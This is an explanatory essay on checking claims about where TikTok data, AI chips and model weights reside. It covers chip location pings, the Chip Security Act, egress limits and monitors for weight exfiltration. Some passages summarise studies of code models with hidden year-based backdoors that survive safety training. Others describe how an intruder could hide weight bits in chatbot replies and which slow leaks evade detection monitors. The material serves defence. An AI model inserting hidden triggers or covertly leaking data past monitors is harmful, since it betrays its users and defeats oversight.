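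Congress decided that hosting was not enough, and in April 2024 it ordered ByteDance to sell its US assets by the following January or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump chose not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes letters in which the attorney general gave Apple, Google, Oracle and others a legal rationale for continuing to do business with TikTok. Reading only the statute would therefore have given a badly wrong picture of TikTok's position that year.

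A joint venture took over TikTok's US app in January 2026. WHMI reports that ByteDance holds 19.9 percent of the venture and American and global investors hold the other 80.1 percent. The 2024 law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary once owners from that country hold 20 percent, so ByteDance's stake is just under that threshold. The venture manages the app's algorithm and data collection under a mostly American board, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West*. Reuters had earlier reported that ByteDance would keep TikTok's US business operations but give up control of the data, content and algorithm.

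Oracle now has three roles in the venture. MeriTalk lists it among the lead investors and says that Oracle's cloud will store the user data. TikTok has also made Oracle the "security partner" that audits whether the venture keeps its security terms. Oracle is in some ways well placed to do this, because it can see activity on its own machines that a visiting auditor might miss. But it would be reporting on a company that it partly owns and that pays it for hosting, so a clean report from Oracle should persuade an outsider less than one from an inspector with no stake in the result.

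The US government has nevertheless accepted the new arrangement. A 2022 law banned TikTok from federal employees' work devices if ByteDance, or an entity it owned, provided the app. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the ban no longer applied, because it read "owned" to mean that ByteDance held a controlling stake. Mike Masnick (2026) of the website Techdirt objects that Congress wrote "owned", not "controlled". He adds that Western investors already held about 60 percent of ByteDance before the deal, so shareholdings had never been a good guide to what people feared.

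On the security risk, the Office relied on statements in a letter from the joint venture's general counsel. Lying to the government can be a crime, so such a letter is stronger evidence than an advertisement. But it came from the party that wanted the ban lifted, and even a sincere lawyer may not know what every engineer at ByteDance is able to do. On 10 August the White House budget office withdrew its guidance on the ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) is three sentences long, cites the legal opinion and mentions no technical test. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in the decision, as quoted in EPIC's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* (2026).

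Critics mostly dispute how TikTok operates rather than who owns its shares. The 2024 law also forbids a continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, such as cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. Investors in TikTok's competitors allege in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that the relationship continues and that ByteDance can still take data from US users. A whistleblower has asked to join the case. These are allegations, and the original plaintiffs have a financial interest in TikTok's troubles. The 80.1 percent ownership figure can't settle the allegations because they concern working access, which could be checked using records of who connected to the systems and where the algorithm's updates came from.

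### A Chinese model on American machines

The same distinctions help with a common choice in AI. Suppose a US bank wants an assistant that answers staff questions and writes code. A US company offers one built on a Chinese developer's open-weight model. The US company has downloaded the weights, runs them in Virginia, and describes the service in its brochure as "fully American-hosted".

Hosting the model in the US does remove an important risk. If the bank used the Chinese developer's own online service, its questions would reach the developer, and Chinese law could require the developer to share them. With the US host, the developer normally receives nothing, because a file of weights can't send data by itself. The Chinese government can still give the developer orders, but the developer has no copy of the bank's data to hand over. US authorities could demand the data from the host instead,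 though this will probably concern a US bank less than a French one.

Whether a hosted model can leak data depends on how the host has set it up. Some models come with extra code, and some file formats can run hidden commands when a computer opens them. An assistant that can browse the web or send email could also pass information to outsiders if prompted to. The host can use a safer file format, read the extra code and block outgoing connections the service doesn't need. A bank using the service can ask for the network rules and have a tester try to get data out. The bank would learn much more from these than from the address of the data centre.

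Moving the weights to Virginia doesn't change the behaviour the model learned in training. The model may avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, or give slanted answers about them. It may also write worse code in some circumstances, which is more worrying for a bank. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests on the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The model produced code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive wording, and about 27 percent of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had intended this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules.

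Deliberate sabotage is possible too. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behavior. The researchers built these models to study the problem, so the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same. But it shows that a US host can't promise a model is free of sabotage just because the host has retrained it.

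The bank cannot prove by testing that the model has no hidden trigger, because no set of tests can cover every possible prompt. It can limit the damage by having people or other tools review the code, and by keeping the assistant away from systems where a single bad action would be serious. The same precautions make sense for an American model, since mistakes in training can happen anywhere. The developer's nationality does affect who might have ordered a trigger and whether the bank could sue.

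Open weights also let the bank record the hash of the exact model file, which most American services don't allow, and require the host to give notice before changing it. The bank can then hire its own testers or read what other people have found in the same file. Afterward, it may know more about the Chinese model than about a closed American one, though it still couldn't rule out a trigger that nobody had thought to try.

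## Claims about where the chips are

The host in that example says that its machines are in Virginia. The bank could visit the building, but a visitor would see only racks of equipment and couldn't tell which ones process the bank's queries. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, so it matters whether chips sold to a company in Malaysia stay there.

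Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are rough because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected, but trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024–25, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

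Paperwork is a weak check because the smugglers write much of it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

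### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly enough, it can't be far away. The check has five steps:

1. The verifier sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place such as Singapore.
2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a timer.
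3. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
5. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise a smuggler could collect signed replies in Malaysia, ship the chip to China, and play the replies back from an ordinary computer left in Malaysia.

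The conversion in the last step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 km of distance. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 100 km per millisecond of round trip.

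Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese electronics trade, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 2,600 ÷ 150 milliseconds, or a little over 17.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance in ordinary fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
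| 3 ms | 450 km | 300 km | No |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over an unusually fast link |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A cautious verifier uses the light-speed column, because a smuggler might pay for a radio link that is faster than fibre. This puts honest operators at little disadvantage. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so their chips often look farther away than they are. Even so, a chip in Malaysia can reply to a signal from Singapore in far less than 17 milliseconds.

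The 8-millisecond reply is very strong evidence that the chip isn't in mainland China, because a chip there could not have replied that fast. It is much weaker evidence that the chip is in Malaysia, because Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,200 km of Singapore and a chip in either could reply just as fast. The verifier can narrow the area by adding landmarks, such as a second server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply to that server within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 150 km of the city. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

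### What a slow or missing reply means

The 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested network, so it doesn't prove whether the chip is still in Malaysia. A smuggler can always hide a chip's location by adding delay, but can't make the chip look closer than it is, because that would require removing the delay caused by distance.

The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, which removes most of the delay from ordinary congestion. If one chip never responds in under 30 milliseconds while others at the same declared address respond in 3, someone should inspect it. AI Frontiers notes that deliberate delay tends to produce a very wide range of possible locations, sometimes the whole globe, which would itself be a warning to regulators.

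A chip that doesn't respond is harder to interpret, because it may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in China. If a system ignored silent chips, a smuggler could defeat it by unplugging the network cable, but treating every silent chip as smuggled would overwhelm investigators.

All of this assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would then answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but some smugglers may have enough money at stake to buy them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by physical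 traits of its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, compares pings with the alternatives. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied these criteria to five categories:

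- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well. GPS, for example, is more precise than a ping, but its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are fairly easy to fake.

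To compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, a result that holds in every scenario is more convincing than a result from only one, provided that the real situation resembles at least some of the scenarios.

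CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* put a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing servers could reduce this, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google machines. Even the highest of these figures is small next to the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to a *Financial Times* investigation, reached China in three months. But a ping only produces a lead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few staff to follow it up.

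CSET expects location checks to help by generating leads and by making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings", which it thinks have received too little attention and limit the idea's net value.

One limit is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At light speed, a timing error of a fifth of a millisecond is enough to cause that much uncertainty. This matters little for telling Malaysia from China but more for the bank, because a ping could support the claim that a machine is in northern Virginia without showing which building it is in. CSET therefore recommends pings for routine checks and physical inspections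 for following up leads.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment (the original bill allowed 180 days) to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

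The Act would let the Commerce Department choose whether to rely on pings, facility inspections or written statements from companies. That choice matters more than the passage of the Act, because a smuggler's shell company would sign a statement as readily as an honest buyer would, but it could not make a chip in Shenzhen answer a ping from Singapore within 8 milliseconds.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill describes the inspections as "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could have time to prepare.

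As of early December 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

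The chip industry has opposed the Act. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia told him something different in private. MIT Technology Review interviewed Foster in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

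Foster wants the Act to pass, so the account alone would be weak evidence that location checks are feasible. But Nvidia had already built a tool that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, and independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. It is therefore hard to defend calling rough location checks "infeasible". "Untested" is fairer, since a demonstration with cooperative users shows little about how well the system would work against smugglers trying to beat it.

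### Who runs the check

Nvidia's tool is called Fleet Intelligence. When Reuters first reported on it in December 2025, it was an optional software update for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* explains that it would roughly locate a chip from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported the next day that the requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. BIS is meant to use the results in audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of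 the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

The requirement also leaves out some of the most likely smugglers. A shell company that buys servers and vanishes isn't running a cloud service, so a rule for neoclouds would not clearly cover it.

A reader should also ask what the party running the check would lose by finding a problem.

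| Who runs the check | Why it is well placed | Why its result might be too favourable |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that bought the chips | It knows its own machines | It may be the one diverting them |
| Nvidia | It designed the chips and can identify them | It earns money from the sales, and a finding of large-scale smuggling could bring tighter export limits |
| BIS | It sells no chips and can punish violations | It has too few staff to follow up every lead |
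| A certified outside body | It can specialise in the work and sell nothing else | It may depend on the industry for its fees |

Nvidia would be badly embarrassed if investigators found smuggling that its own tool had missed, and it has politicians to satisfy, but it also has reason not to look too hard. It is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, reports that the post was originally going to answer to a board committee. That would have made the person looking for diverted chips more independent of the person responsible for selling them.

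CSET recommends that an outside body certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single organisation to track where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. If each owner reports only on its own chips, no one may be responsible for a chip that goes missing between a distributor and a reseller.

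Until an outside body does this, BIS could at least ask for the raw timings instead of a list of approved locations. It could also run a few landmark servers of its own and compare the results. A cloud company or chip maker that wanted to hide a diverted chip would then have to fake timings measured by a server it doesn't control.

### The backdoor objection

Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to give the government access to encrypted communications through a backdoor built into the equipment. They fear that a chip that responds to US government servers might also let the government spy on its users or switch it off. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown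 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). If foreign buyers believe such claims, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Supporters reply that a ping doesn't need any of these features. The chip signs a random number, which reveals the chip's rough location but nothing about the data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying the Act doesn't require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Experts consulted by Reuters also said location could be verified without weakening a chip's security.

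The reply works well for a ping alone, but less well for anything else that might be sent with it. Fleet Intelligence collects signal delays and also telemetry, which is routine data about server performance. A customer has good reason to ask what that data includes and who receives it. The political fear has some basis too. In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose licences for operating advanced chips. A foreign buyer can accept that the present Act contains no kill switch and still wonder whether a later one will. Publishing the code that answers the pings, and letting customers confirm that their chips run only that code, would ease this worry more than another slogan would.

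### Who is using a chip that stayed put

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them. It could rent 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them over the internet, and download the finished weights to Shenzhen. Every chip would respond to the Singapore landmark in 3 milliseconds before, during and after the work, and the cloud company's statement that its chips were in Malaysia would be true. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more generally that a chip's location means something only in context.

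On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. IANS reports the department's reasoning that companies could otherwise get around the restrictions by buying computing services from data centres in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule concerns Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it will apply the rule to servers worldwide.

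Checking compliance with a rule like this takes different evidence: who the customer is, who ultimately pays and where the people logging in are. A shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, so a name on a contract isn't enough. The cloud company usually holds these records, but it loses revenue if it turns a customer away.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is being used for. A chip in an approved country responds to a ping the same way whether it is forecasting the weather or running a stolen model.

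### Proof of Cloud

Customers often care more about whose building a machine is in than which country it is in. Some processors that support attestation also hide a program's data from whoever operates the machine, but the statement they sign doesn't include their location. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), the data protection holds up well against malicious software, but researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated it using equipment costing under $1,000. An operator could therefore tell customers that its service runs at a reputable cloud company but actually run it in a garage, where it could tamper with the hardware and read their data.

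Their system requires two signed statements instead of one. The processor signs the first, and the verifier can trace that signature to the manufacturer, Intel. A separate security component, called a Trusted Platform Module, signs the second, and that signature traces to the cloud company that owns the machine. Both statements include measurements of the software loaded at startup. The system cross-checks these measurements and ties the two statements to the same physical computer. This is meant to stop someone from cheating by combining a genuine processor statement from the garage with a genuine cloud statement from a machine at Google. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and report that it slowed the servers very little.

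Proof of Cloud shows that a program is running on a computer that the cloud company has certified as its own. It doesn't use timing or measure distance, so a customer who wants to know which data centre houses the computer still has to rely on the company's records. The design also assumes that the company won't attack its own machines, on the grounds that the damage to its reputation would far outweigh any gain. That assumption is plausible for ordinary commercial data, but less reassuring if a government could order the company to help.

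The strength of the proof depends on who made the promise. If a small AI company says that it runs its service on Google's servers, Google's certificate is evidence from a party that the small company doesn't control. If Google says where its own servers are, the certificate adds little, because Google issued it. A timed reply to a landmark that somebody else runs would be better evidence, at least for locating the servers to within about 20 miles.

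## Claims about where the model weights are

Unlike a chip, a model's weights can be in several places at once, because they are files that can be copied. When a developer says "our weights are in Virginia", it usually wants customers to believe that no copy is anywhere else. An inspector in Virginia can compare hashes to confirm that a copy of the right model is there, but can't confirm that it is the only one, because stealing a copy would leave the one in Virginia unchanged.

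### Where copies normally are

Even a developer that has never had a thief keeps many copies.

| Place | Why a copy is there | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Engineers save snapshots so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Inference sites, where the model answers customers | Each group of chips loads its own copy | The developer or its cloud provider |
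| Cloud partners | A cloud company sells the model through its own service | The cloud company |
| Backups | A fire or a mistake could destroy the originals | A storage provider, often in another region |
| Customer-controlled data centres | A bank or a ministry won't send its data out, so the developer installs the model there | The customer |

Developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected this to become rarer.

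"Our weights are in Virginia" is therefore probably false if a customer takes it literally, even when the developer is honest.

### What an auditor could check

Checking where the weights are starts with an inventory that lists every copy, its hash, its location, the reason it exists, the person responsible for it and its planned deletion date. An auditor can visit the listed machines to confirm that the copies exist. It is more revealing to pick servers at random and ask which entry covers the weights on them, because this might turn up an unlisted copy. The cloud provider's bills may also reveal storage that the developer has forgotten. Customers can't do any of these checks themselves, and even an auditor won't find a stolen copy on a stranger's computer.

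Controlling the encryption keys makes the problem smaller. If the developer encrypts every stored copy, a thief who takes a file also needs the key, and the developer can keep far fewer keys than copies. An auditor can examine the device that holds the keys and see which people and programs may use them. But encryption doesn't protect copies made before encryption began, or the readable weights that the chips use to run the model.

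The number of people and programs that can reach the readable weights therefore matters. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for defending weights against the most capable governments. The rules would keep the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a part of the network with no connection to the internet. Only software that staff had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the surrounding rooms without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

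A developer could probably publish the number of people and programs with access to the weights without helping a thief much. An auditor could check both numbers against the access system, and compare the named accounts with the lists of staff and contractors. A low number doesn't prove that the weights are safe. But if the number of people rose from 12 to 300 in a year, customers would know that access had widened, which they couldn't learn from a promise of "strictly limited access".

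Two-person approval means that no employee acting alone can export the weights or use the keys to them. Thiergart and colleagues want the computer system to enforce this, for example by splitting a key between two people, because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against a sophisticated adversary. This is one of the easier measures to check, because the auditor can ask an engineer to attempt an export alone and confirm that the system blocks it. A written rule requiring two managers to sign off is weaker evidence. Neither version stops two employees who conspire, or an intruder who bypasses the approval system.

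### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than passwords, so a developer can make them slow to copy out by limiting how fast data can leave the building. The limits that Anthropic announced in May 2025 rely on this.

Consider a model with a trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits, and the time to copy it is:

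time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the copy takes about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 100 billion parameters, two bytes each | 0.2 TB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
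| 30 billion parameters, two bytes each | 0.06 TB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

Compressed models are often nearly as good as the originals, so a developer should base its limit on the size of the smallest version worth stealing. It should also account for every site that holds a copy, since ten sites that each allow 10 Mbit/s could together release the full 2 TB in under two days.

A delay of 18.5 days helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time, which requires an alarm that somebody reads. Thiergart and colleagues would set the limit so low that even an unnoticed theft would take too long to be worthwhile. They want hardware to enforce it, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it, and they ask for monitoring as well. To make 2 TB take two years to steal, the limit would have to be about a quarter of a megabit per second, far slower than an ordinary home connection.

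A tight limit on outgoing data is practical only if very little needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the models are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and say that a developer otherwise needs other controls. A research network can meet this condition by sending out short results and keeping the larger intermediate data inside. Anything larger would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. A popular chatbot can't meet the condition, because a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day needs at least 93 Mbit/s, and 2 TB of weights could leave at that speed in two days.

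An auditor can test a limit on outgoing data by trying to send out a large dummy file and timing it. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft standard builds, calls for such tests. The auditor would also have to trace the cables to confirm that the building has no other connection, and ask who receives the alarms overnight.

### Leaks hidden in ordinary replies

A chatbot has to send replies, so its developer can't block all outgoing data. An intruder who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, a form of steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by checking whether the replies are the ones the model should have given.

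A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt and the same seed, the same model should pick the same token again. The check uses this in three steps:

1. The server that faces customers records each prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model.
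2. An isolated second server reruns a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates if the replies differ by more than honest error would explain.

Honest errors do happen. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how much work they have, and a tiny difference can tip a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left more than one possibility for only about 2 percent of tokens. Where the second server would accept just one token, an intruder can't hide anything without risking an alarm. Where it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden data, and where it would accept eight, three bits:

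hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Adding these up over a whole reply gives a ceiling on what anyone could hide in it undetected, however clever the method.

Rinberg and colleagues tested open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the check cut the amount an intruder could leak to less than 0.5 percent of what it would be otherwise. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, for example from about a day to over 200 days for a 1 TB model. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. The difference matters because a busy service generates billions of tokens a day and somebody has to investigate the alarms.

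The check takes fairly little compute because the second server already has the complete reply and can examine all the tokens in one pass, which is much less work than writing them. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. Rinberg and colleagues assume 1 TB of text a day, or 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 percent of them carried hidden data, a random check of one message in 5,000 would include about 1,000 messages with hidden data each day.

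A working monitor also has to decide when many small oddities add up to an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, do this with a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every reply:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor uses trusted traffic to estimate q, a cautious upper limit on how often honest replies contain such a mismatch. λ sets how far a single reply can move the score.

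Suppose that q is 10 percent and λ is 5. A suspicious reply then multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. If an honest server produces suspicious replies 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Four suspicious replies in a row would raise it from 1 to 915, past the alarm threshold of 200. A theorem in probability guarantees that an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of reaching that threshold, however long it runs. The method allows another 0.5 percent for the chance that the estimate of q is too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The full method averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to set q, so a developer may have to recalibrate after an update.

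Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models, each with 1,000 resampled streams of 250 replies. The monitor always caught an intruder who didn't know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. When the intruder did know the seeds, the monitor caught faster leaks on some models but missed some slow ones. They also tried the 2025 classification, raising an alarm at the first token it rated "dangerous". That rule never caught the intruder without the seeds, and it raised false alarms on nearly all the honest streams. The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left each developer to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

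The leaks that the newer monitor missed carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a service writing 250 billion tokens a day (roughly 1 TB of text) would need almost six years to leak 2 TB of weights. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, this slow rate does not protect small secrets, so a developer should keep the encryption keys for its backups off the machines that answer customers.

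These results hold only if the second server is trustworthy, the logs are tamper-evident, and the intruder can't predict which replies the second server will check. The method does nothing about a stolen disk or a copy on a laptop. The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the example above. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, and the inventory should include that copy.

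Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic or anyone else has installed such a monitor. An auditor could find out by asking the developer to plant a harmless hidden message in some test replies and waiting to see whether anyone raises the alarm.

### RAND's five levels

These measures can be strict or lax, and people usually describe the overall result on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attackers that the defences should be able to stop.

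| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who look for easy targets or make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as those of major governments |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the best of those organisations |

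The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others because it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the defences would work. Thiergart and colleagues compare the attacker at this level to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND's levels concern the attacker and have little to do with geography, so weights that have never left a single building in Virginia could still be at SL1. RAND's report considered 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

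The scale is still in use, and others have built on it. RAND has extended it to research know-how, such as techniques for training better models. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival that learned the techniques might train a similar model without stealing the weights, so a developer could keep its promise about weights and still lose much of its lead.

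The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and that on their present path they probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to get there sooner.

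### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies. All of them except Naver, a South Korean company, cover weight security in their policies. Most of the companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, define thresholds of dangerous capability and promise stronger safeguards as a model approaches them. The developer usually decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so customers have reason to ask which threshold applies to the current model and what protection is in place now.

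Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. RAND's similarly named SL3 covers insiders, but eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. It was mainly concerned that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also judged that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. These priorities may be sensible, but the promise offers little to a customer who is mainly worried about spies on the staff.

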